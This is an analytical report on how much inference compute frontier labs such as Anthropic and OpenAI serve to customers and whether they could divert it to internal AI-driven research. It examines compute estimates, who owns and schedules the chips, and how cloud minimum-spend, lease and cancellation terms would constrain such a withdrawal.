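# Cloud ownership, customer contracts and service commitments as limits on withdrawing AI inference capacity

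## What does it mean to withdraw inference capacity, and why would a lab do it?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each time someone gives a trained model a question or task, computers have to run the model. This is called inference, and inference for customers is called serving. Serving takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, mainly from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

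Withdrawing inference capacity means taking some or all of the machines that serve a lab's customers and putting them to another use, most plausibly the lab's own research. This would have made little commercial sense a few years ago, when chips that weren't serving customers mostly sat idle until human researchers thought of an experiment to run. It makes more sense if AI systems do the research, because the lab could then use each machine to run an AI researcher instead of serving customers.

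### Three uses for the same machines

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers brings in the money. Capability research trains stronger models and runs experiments to find better methods. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing them or working out what happens inside them. Research compute is the compute used for capability and safety research combined.

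Labs also use inference for research. They run their own models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, and many of these agents write code and run experiments for the next model. An agent that fixes software for a bank uses a chip in much the same way as an agent that fixes the lab's training code, so a lab could move a machine from customer work to its own research with few other changes.

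Anthropic already uses most of its compute for research. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

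The three uses compete for capacity in the short run because new capacity arrives slowly and often depends on other companies, though over a few years a lab can rent more machines. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined the revised prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. It counted $213.8 billion of compute commitments that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys more expensive short-term compute, about $5 billion worth in a single quarter.

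Other buyers want the same chips. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them (*AI scaling*). A lab that wants many more research machines this quarter will therefore look at the ones now serving customers. Anthropic spent years building software that can do part of this reassignment by deciding which work runs on which chips across its cloud suppliers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such software only helps on machines where the lab has the right to choose the work.

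### What a research machine might be worth

AI already does a good deal of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, with about 30,000 agents working there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. People still set the broad direction and make the important decisions.

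Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what happens if this continues. If AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single developer's current compute could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ. That workforce would build better and cheaper AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. This loop is called an intelligence explosion.

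*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the number of AI researchers a lab can run as A × K / c, where K is the lab's inference compute, A is the quality of its algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. This assumes all inference compute goes to research. If serving customers leaves research only a share s, the number is s × A × K / c. A lab that raised s from a quarter to a half would double its number of AI researchers without buying more chips. It could also use the extra compute to run fewer but smarter models or to let each one think for longer, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out.

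Doubling the staff probably wouldn't double the progress, because researchers need experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, using data on four labs from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two reasonable set-ups. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input readily replaces the other and near 0 when more of one is no use without more of the other. The simpler set-up gave 2.58. The second, which counts only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because both rely on 27 data points and a rough guess at how much compute each lab used for experiments.

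The disagreement matters less than it might seem for a lab considering withdrawal. If experiments are the bottleneck, the lab can run them on the freed machines. But it can do that only once, because it has a limited number of customers to take machines from, and other obstacles would remain. The obstacles Chan and colleagues mention include ideas that get harder to find, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take three months or more no matter how many agents are waiting for the result.

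A lab might withdraw inference capacity if it expected research to be worth more than the sales it replaced. In late summer 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use or for governments. The trade-off between using compute for research and using it to serve customers came up in ten of the interviews. One participant suggested, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. These are the views of the 25 people who accepted out of 182 invited.

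Withdrawing inference capacity can also mean giving up a lot of revenue. According to Forlini, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If serving used less than a third of that compute, as it did over the half-year, each dollar spent on serving compute brought in more than six dollars of revenue. A withdrawal makes financial sense only if the compute is worth more than that in research. But six dollars is an average, and users of a free chatbot bring in little or nothing, so a lab could free some machines while giving up far less revenue than the average suggests.

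Competition gives a lab reasons both to withdraw inference capacity and to keep selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believes an early lead will compound has a reason to put everything into research. But the customers it drops can go to a rival, and their money will help buy the rival's next chips. Interviewees cited financial pressure as a reason to keep selling in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought researchers forget that labs must keep raising billions and that investors want to see revenue grow.

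### Models too dangerous to sell

A lab might also stop offering a model because it thinks the model is unsafe. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which seems right, since Mills traces some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models.

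Anthropic has held back at least two models. In April 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what hackers might do with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Cost was also a factor. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, Anthropic called the model very expensive to serve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plan to offer it externally. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell.

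A lab can withhold its newest model without withdrawing capacity if it keeps serving the previous model on the same number of machines. Withholding leads to withdrawal when the lab needs machines to run the new model on a large scale for its own purposes, or when customers leave because the older model no longer satisfies them.

### Degrees of withdrawal

In a total withdrawal, the lab no longer serves any customers, so it loses all its sales and has to deal with every customer contract at once. In a partial withdrawal, it takes capacity from some customers or products, and it can choose to cut where it is paid least or has promised least. Nearly all the reasons to think a lab might withdraw capacity apply to partial withdrawal.

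A lab can also withdraw capacity openly, by announcing a date when a service will end, or gradually, by letting the service become scarcer, slower or more expensive. Outsiders would find a gradual withdrawal hard to see, which is one reason to care about what labs publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed how the company divides its compute as one of three measures of AI progress. The company reasoned that outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Some proposals for slowing AI down would go further and regulate how labs divide their compute. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would make a large withdrawal illegal by requiring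 a lab to give at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and 25 percent to published safety research.

Refusing new demand is a milder step than withdrawing capacity, but over time it can have much the same effect. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, and 45 percent of it serves customers at the start. If the lab kept that serving capacity fixed and gave every new machine to research, customers' share would fall to 22.5 percent after six months and about 11 percent after a year, without any machines being taken from them. The lab would owe much less to the people it turned away than to those it had already signed up. An existing customer whose needs are growing may still experience the freeze as a cut.

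### The chain behind a single request

Who could object when a lab withdraws capacity depends on which companies are in the chain between the chip and the customer. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company pastes a forty-page claim into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. Six parties are involved in producing that summary. The insurer is the customer. It bought the assistant from a reseller, a software firm that sells access to a lab's model. The reseller's program sends the text to the lab, whose software picks a machine to run the model. The lab rents that machine from a cloud company. The cloud company leases the chips from a finance company and rents the hall from a data centre operator, which supplies the power and cooling.

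The machine in this case is dedicated capacity. The lab rents it for its own use and decides what runs on it, so it could give the machine to a research agent a minute later. Cloud companies also sell labs' models to their own customers through services they run, such as Amazon Bedrock. If the software firm had bought the model there, the cloud company would also have been the reseller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count the machines behind such services as the lab's capacity. The lab and the cloud company share the revenue from them.

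Real supply chains are more complicated. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips behind one set of Anthropic's deals, Forlini reports, and partners will find the sites and power for the data centres that Anthropic is now setting up for itself, and will run the buildings. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, but they also compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own compute needs first.

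A few terms in the contracts between cloud companies, labs and customers matter for withdrawal. On the supply side, the main one is the minimum-spend commitment, or take-or-pay, under which the lab promises the cloud company a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Labs take this on without a matching commitment from their customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. A minimum-spend commitment doesn't forbid withdrawal, since the lab owes the same money whether it uses the machines to summarise insurance claims or train a model. But a lab that withdraws capacity from customers must keep paying the cloud company after those customers stop paying the lab.

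The software firm may have paid for reserved throughput, a set processing rate that the seller holds for it. Otherwise it shares the machines with other customers under a rate limit, a cap on how much it may use in a given time. It may also have a service level agreement (SLA), a promise about availability or speed with a stated remedy if the seller misses it. The usual remedy is a service credit, which reduces the next bill. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

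Suppose the lab wants the clerk's machine for research. The finance company may care only about its lease payments, but the cloud company may want the machine for itself, and the software firm may have a contract that entitles it to an answer. Which of these parties can slow or stop the withdrawal, and which can only charge the lab for it?

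## How much capacity serves customers, who owns it, and who decides what runs on it?

Several companies usually share control of an AI chip. One owns it, and another may run the building, including its power and cooling. Someone schedules the jobs, deciding which program runs on which chip and when. Someone can also cut off access, either because a contract allows it or because they can switch the machine off. A lab that wants to move a machine from customers to research must be able to schedule jobs on it. The lab doesn't need to own the machine or the building, as long as the owners and operators don't interfere.

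Labs get their computing power from a parent company, by renting machines for their own use, or through a cloud company that runs their models for its own customers.

### A parent company's own fleet

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each belong to a larger company that owns its own chips. The parent decides how many machines the lab gets, and the lab schedules its own work within that allocation. Meta has also started renting capacity, and its publicly reported deals with four cloud companies total $7 billion to $8 billion a year, although little of that capacity was probably running by the end of 2025.

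An AI lab inside a larger company has to compete with the parent's other businesses for machines. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips it rents to outsiders such as Anthropic and chips that run its own Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's research and model serving together used about 46 percent of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

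A parent can therefore give its lab more research compute without reducing the capacity that serves the lab's customers, for instance by taking machines from the advertising system. It can also give its lab less compute. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own lab. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Colossus 1 and the neighbouring Colossus 2 together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though SpaceX is now expanding Colossus 2.

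### Dedicated capacity

In 2026 OpenAI rented its machines mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Anthropic had relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX during the year. Microsoft alone received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 (the direct cost of providing what it sold), according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which used accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron.

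Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is an example of dedicated capacity. Amazon built it for Anthropic and filled it with about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Amazon owns the chips, but Anthropic decides whether they serve customers or train the next version of Claude.

Amazon could physically shut Anthropic out of the campus tomorrow, but whether it has the right to do so depends on their contract. Terms vary between contracts. For example, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's deals with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

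The right to schedule jobs is of little use if the jobs won't run on the available chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Software written for one kind of chip often needs reworking before it runs well on another. Forlini reports that the software Anthropic uses to place work across its clouds therefore matches each job to a suitable chip, which also keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any single supplier.

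Suppose Anthropic withdraws capacity from customers because its researchers need Nvidia chips, but the customers it drops were using Trainium. The software could move some of the remaining customers from Nvidia chips to the freed Trainium chips, leaving the Nvidia chips for the researchers. This only works for models that Anthropic has already adapted to both kinds of chip.

#### Anthropic Direct

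As part of an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is setting up data centres for itself to rely less on the cloud companies. It leases the chips from some firms, while others run the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these data centres began operating in 2026 and names Fluidstack as one of the companies that develop and operate such sites. Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later, so it can install whichever chips suit it then.

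Anthropic gets more say over its machines this way, but it still doesn't own much. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started and were due to start between 2026 and 2028. Direct will therefore matter more for a withdrawal in a few years than for one today.

It also changes who might object to a withdrawal. A company that only leases out chips or runs a building has no model of its own to run on the machines, so it has less reason than Amazon or Google to want them back. Anthropic still depends partly on Google, though, since it has an agreement to lease Google's chips through Broadcom, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

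### Cloud-run model services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their own services, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models too. The cloud company owns the machines and decides how many of them run the model. Epoch AI says OpenAI has no operational control over the machines Microsoft uses to run the OpenAI models it sells, so OpenAI couldn't give them to its researchers.

OpenAI doesn't pay for the compute Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20 percent of the revenue from those sales, but under terms renegotiated in April 2026 it gives nothing. Anthropic does pay for the compute behind cloud companies' sales of Claude. It counts all the revenue from those sales as its own and passes part of it to the cloud company.

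Epoch AI says only that a lab "may lack operational control" over machines it is paying for. Whether Anthropic could take such machines back depends partly on the licence under which the cloud company offers the model.

The table shows who normally holds each power.

| Arrangement | Holds title to the chips | Runs the building | Schedules the jobs | Can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company's own fleet | Parent | Parent | Lab, within the share its parent allows | Parent |
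| Dedicated capacity from a cloud company | Cloud company, or a firm that leases chips to it | Cloud company or a data centre operator | Lab | Cloud company, subject to the contract |
| Dedicated capacity under Anthropic Direct | Firm that leases out the chips | Data centre partner | Anthropic | Either partner, subject to its contract |
| Cloud-run model service | Cloud company, or a firm that leases chips to it | Cloud company or a data centre operator | Cloud company | Cloud company; the lab's own power depends on the licence |

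A lab can start withdrawing inference capacity on its own only where it schedules the jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic schedule the jobs on most of their compute, although the exact share is uncertain, particularly for Anthropic.

### How much capacity each lab has

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in gigawatts of power. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs at the end of 2025, but these don't separate research from serving customers.

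| Lab | Best estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip holdings and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip holdings and a guess at the lab's share |
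| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its known data centres |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that the company reported for the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI divides that power among types of chip by assuming that the machines OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. By its figures, a megawatt runs roughly 690 H100s or about 480 of the newer GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of them amounts to about 1,210 H100-equivalents. An error about the mix of chips could therefore change the total substantially.

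Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time. This is close to the other method's estimate of 1.74 million. But the same two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 for the end of 2024, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small. Spending suggests an even lower figure, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, while the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or its Amazon and Google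 chips may have been cheaper. A very low figure is unlikely, because the Indiana campus alone accounts for 470,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI has reasonable estimates of how much capacity the parent companies of DeepMind and Meta's lab own. It knows much less about how those companies divide that capacity, and it describes its figure for Meta's lab as rough.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used between 20 and 30 percent of them. The machines that hyperscalers used to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have made up as much as about 5 percent of the total, or some 800,000 H100-equivalents. Adding all of these to the table would count some of them twice, because Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic already includes the machines that run Claude in hyperscalers' clouds, since Anthropic pays for them.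 Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models, which could be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own fleet.

The share of Anthropic's compute used by cloud-run services is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it at roughly a tenth, based on the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies as their share of 2025 revenue and an assumption that they kept 20 to 40 percent of each sale. Newer figures suggest that this estimate is too low. Anthropic made about $2.16 billion, or 47 percent of its revenue, through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces in 2025 and paid them about $351 million for it, according to Liu (2026), in *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？*. The cloud companies therefore kept only about 16 percent of each sale, and sales were about twice what Epoch AI had inferred. If those sales needed as much compute per dollar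 as Anthropic's other sales, cloud-run services used closer to a fifth of its compute. The share would be lower if some of the money was for products that Anthropic runs itself and a cloud company only bills for, as may be the case.

All these estimates are nearly a year old, so they may be well out of date. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $7.3 billion in all of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier.

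### How much of it serves customers

The best recent evidence on the split between serving and research comes from Anthropic's prospectus, but the figures are easy to misread. Kahn gives a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and a further $9.7 billion that he describes as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.9 billion, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, so the $9.7 billion can't all be compute. It is most likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

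Dividing $2.4 billion by $8.9 billion puts serving at 27 percent of the compute, which fits Downing's estimate that less than a third of the bill went on serving customers. The remaining $6.5 billion or so was presumably spent mostly on research. Dividing by $12.1 billion instead would give 20 percent, which is too low.

The 27 percent figure is approximate because cost of revenue doesn't exactly match spending on serving compute. It can include other expenses, such as customer support, which would make the true share smaller. It can also leave out the cost of serving people who don't pay, which would make the share larger. The cloud companies' cut of sales doesn't distort the figure, because Anthropic books it under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

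The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving customers seems to have fallen quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue rose by 135 percent, while its total compute spending roughly quadrupled. Working back from those growth rates puts serving at about 45 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates $2.7 billion for serving and $4.1 billion for research, which makes serving 40 percent. Anthropic could greatly reduce this share while more than doubling its spending on serving customers because it was buying so much new capacity.

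The company may not have planned for the share to fall this far. Liu writes that early in 2026 the press reported an internal forecast of more than $12 billion for training that year and nearly $7 billion for serving paying users. Serving would then be about 37 percent of the combined amount.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Research had a larger share in 2024. An even split would mean about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers at the end of 2025. No equally good figure exists for OpenAI in 2026, and the split may have shifted as much as Anthropic's did.

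The evidence doesn't give a usable number for Google DeepMind. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40 percent of Google's compute, while Epoch AI estimated that all of DeepMind's work takes 46 percent. If both were right, only about 6 percent of Google's compute would be left to run Gemini for all its users, so at least one estimate is probably wrong.

### The most a lab could gain

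These shares put an upper limit on what research could gain from a withdrawal. Let C be the lab's total compute and s the share that serves customers, so that research has (1 − s)C. If the lab withdraws a fraction w of its serving capacity, research gains wsC. Dividing the new amount of research compute by the old gives the factor by which it grows:

1 + ws / (1 − s)

If a lab has 100 identical machines and uses 27 to serve customers, the same share as Anthropic in early 2026, it has 73 left for research. Dropping every customer would let it use all 100 for research, increasing research compute by a factor of 100/73, or 1.37. If 50 of the machines served customers, the same share as OpenAI in 2025, dropping every customer would double research compute.

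| Share of compute that serves customers (s) | Withdraw a quarter | Withdraw half | Withdraw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 percent | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| 50 percent | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Partial withdrawals are more realistic, but they would add little research compute at a lab like Anthropic, which already devotes most of its compute to research. Moving a quarter of its serving capacity to research would give its researchers 9 percent more compute.

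Real gains would probably be smaller, since the formula counts every freed machine as fully useful to researchers from the first day. It also treats shares of spending as shares of machines. If a lab serves customers on cheaper chips than it uses for research, serving takes up a larger share of its machines than of its spending. And a lab that already runs research jobs on serving machines during quiet hours has less to gain from taking them over completely.

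Cloud-run services could lower the limit further for Anthropic. Suppose they account for 47 percent of its serving compute, in line with their share of its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic can't reassign any of those machines. Then w can't exceed 0.53, and research compute could grow by a factor of at most 1.20. If the services account for only a quarter of serving compute, which is closer to Epoch AI's view, the limit is 1.28. The limit for OpenAI doesn't need this correction, because the estimate of its fleet probably already leaves out Microsoft's machines.

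Ordinary growth would soon bring the same gains. If a lab's compute quadruples every year and the split stays the same, its research compute grows by a factor of 1.37 in less than three months and doubles in six. A total withdrawal at Anthropic would therefore put its researchers about three months ahead, before counting the effect of lost revenue on later chip purchases. That might still appeal to a company that thinks a few months could decide the race. It would be more attractive if new chips stopped arriving, because taking capacity from customers would then be the main way left to get more machines.

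The formula is less informative about labs inside large companies, since their parents can also draw on machines that the labs have never used. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and about 1.8 million of them were used for work other than DeepMind's. Moving a quarter of those to DeepMind would have increased its compute by nearly 30 percent without taking anything from the people who use Gemini. Google would have had to take the machines from its other products, such as advertising, or from the companies that rent its chips, including Anthropic.

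## What do the labs' contracts with cloud companies allow?

Contracts between labs and cloud companies mainly set how much the lab pays, how long it must keep paying, and when either side can end the contract. Outsiders know much less about what the lab may do with the machines. Anthropic's prospectus is the clearest source on the terms, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose its large obligations to investors.

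By the final version of its prospectus, in November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the next twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. But the $900.9 billion total includes both unconditional obligations and amounts that Anthropic may never have to pay.

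### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has promised to pay the three big cloud companies a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is the source for the figures below and uses the amended prospectus of 2 November.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
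|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

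Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if its spending falls below a minimum. If the minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $7 billion of capacity, it would also owe the remaining $3 billion. Zinner notes that this duty has some adjustments and exceptions, so Anthropic could owe less.

A machine presumably counts as used whether it serves customers or trains the next model. If so, moving it to research creates no shortfall, though leaving it idle might.

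It isn't clear whether Anthropic's spending on compute for Claude sales through Amazon's service counts towards the $110 billion. If it does, and Anthropic stopped offering Claude there, it would have to find another use for Amazon's machines or pay for capacity it didn't use.

Neither weak demand nor a decision to sell less would release Anthropic from any of the three contracts. But the parties can agree to change the terms, as Anthropic and Google have done. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the first version of the prospectus and $121.3 billion a week later.

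A supplier might also agree to a lower minimum if another customer would pay more for the chips. Google could easily afford to lower Anthropic's minimum. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Adding it Up* that the yearly average of that minimum is about 4 percent of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this but leaves the sum out of its table of commitments. According to Zinner, the price will depend partly on how much capacity arrives and how it is deployed. "Deployed" most likely refers to where and how the chips are installed, but it could conceivably cover what the chips are used for, in which case research and serving might have different prices.

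### Leased chips

Some of Anthropic's commitments are equipment leases. PPC Land's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) puts Anthropic's leases with the chip designer Broadcom at $161.2 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement, which covers more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, which buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the systems to be sold.

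The investors in a deal like this mainly need Anthropic to keep paying rent and the chips to keep their value. Using the chips to train a model instead of serving customers doesn't directly threaten either. But Anthropic could miss rent payments if it gave up so many customers that it ran short of money.

Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic pay some of its rent with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt. Anthropic could therefore lose some sales without immediately needing cash for all its rent, although the delay would be expensive.

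### The SpaceXAI agreements

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, are much easier to leave. Either side can cancel on 90 days' written notice once an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity over terms that run into 2029. It expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering that capacity in December 2026, after which the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month.

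Anthropic could therefore leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the full rate, 90 days of both agreements would cost a little over $9 billion. Anthropic would pay the $120.5 billion if neither agreement were cancelled.

In June, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and that either side could give notice after three months. By October, Anthropic was buying much more capacity, the monthly price had risen about two and a half times, and the earliest date on which either company could give notice had moved from around August to January.

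Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether the company had considered publishing the agreements, SpaceX replied that its business didn't substantially depend on them. It argued that if Anthropic left, other customers would readily take the capacity, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. The price rose after that reply. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that under the October terms, a year of payments from Anthropic would equal about 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

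SpaceXAI is probably already one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX received about the same amount that quarter, $5.0 billion, from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, the SpaceXAI agreements alone would cost nearly as much per quarter as all of Anthropic's compute did in the third quarter. SpaceXAI's share of Anthropic's machines will be smaller than its share of the spending, because short-term compute is more expensive.

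After a withdrawal, Anthropic could use these machines for research, but if it had forgone a lot of revenue, it might prefer to give them up and save $3.1 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceXAI capacity to be the first that Anthropic gives up, because it is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. SpaceX can also end the agreements, and it might do so when Anthropic wants the machines for research.

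### Commitments that Anthropic may never have to pay

Anthropic's commitments totalled $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, and about a quarter of that, $213.8 billion, was conditional or could be terminated.

Many of the conditions concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on a facility. Another supplier, Nscale, only has to make its best efforts to obtain financing. Anthropic's commitment to buy capacity based on AMD's chips depends on the two companies agreeing on certain prices and other terms.

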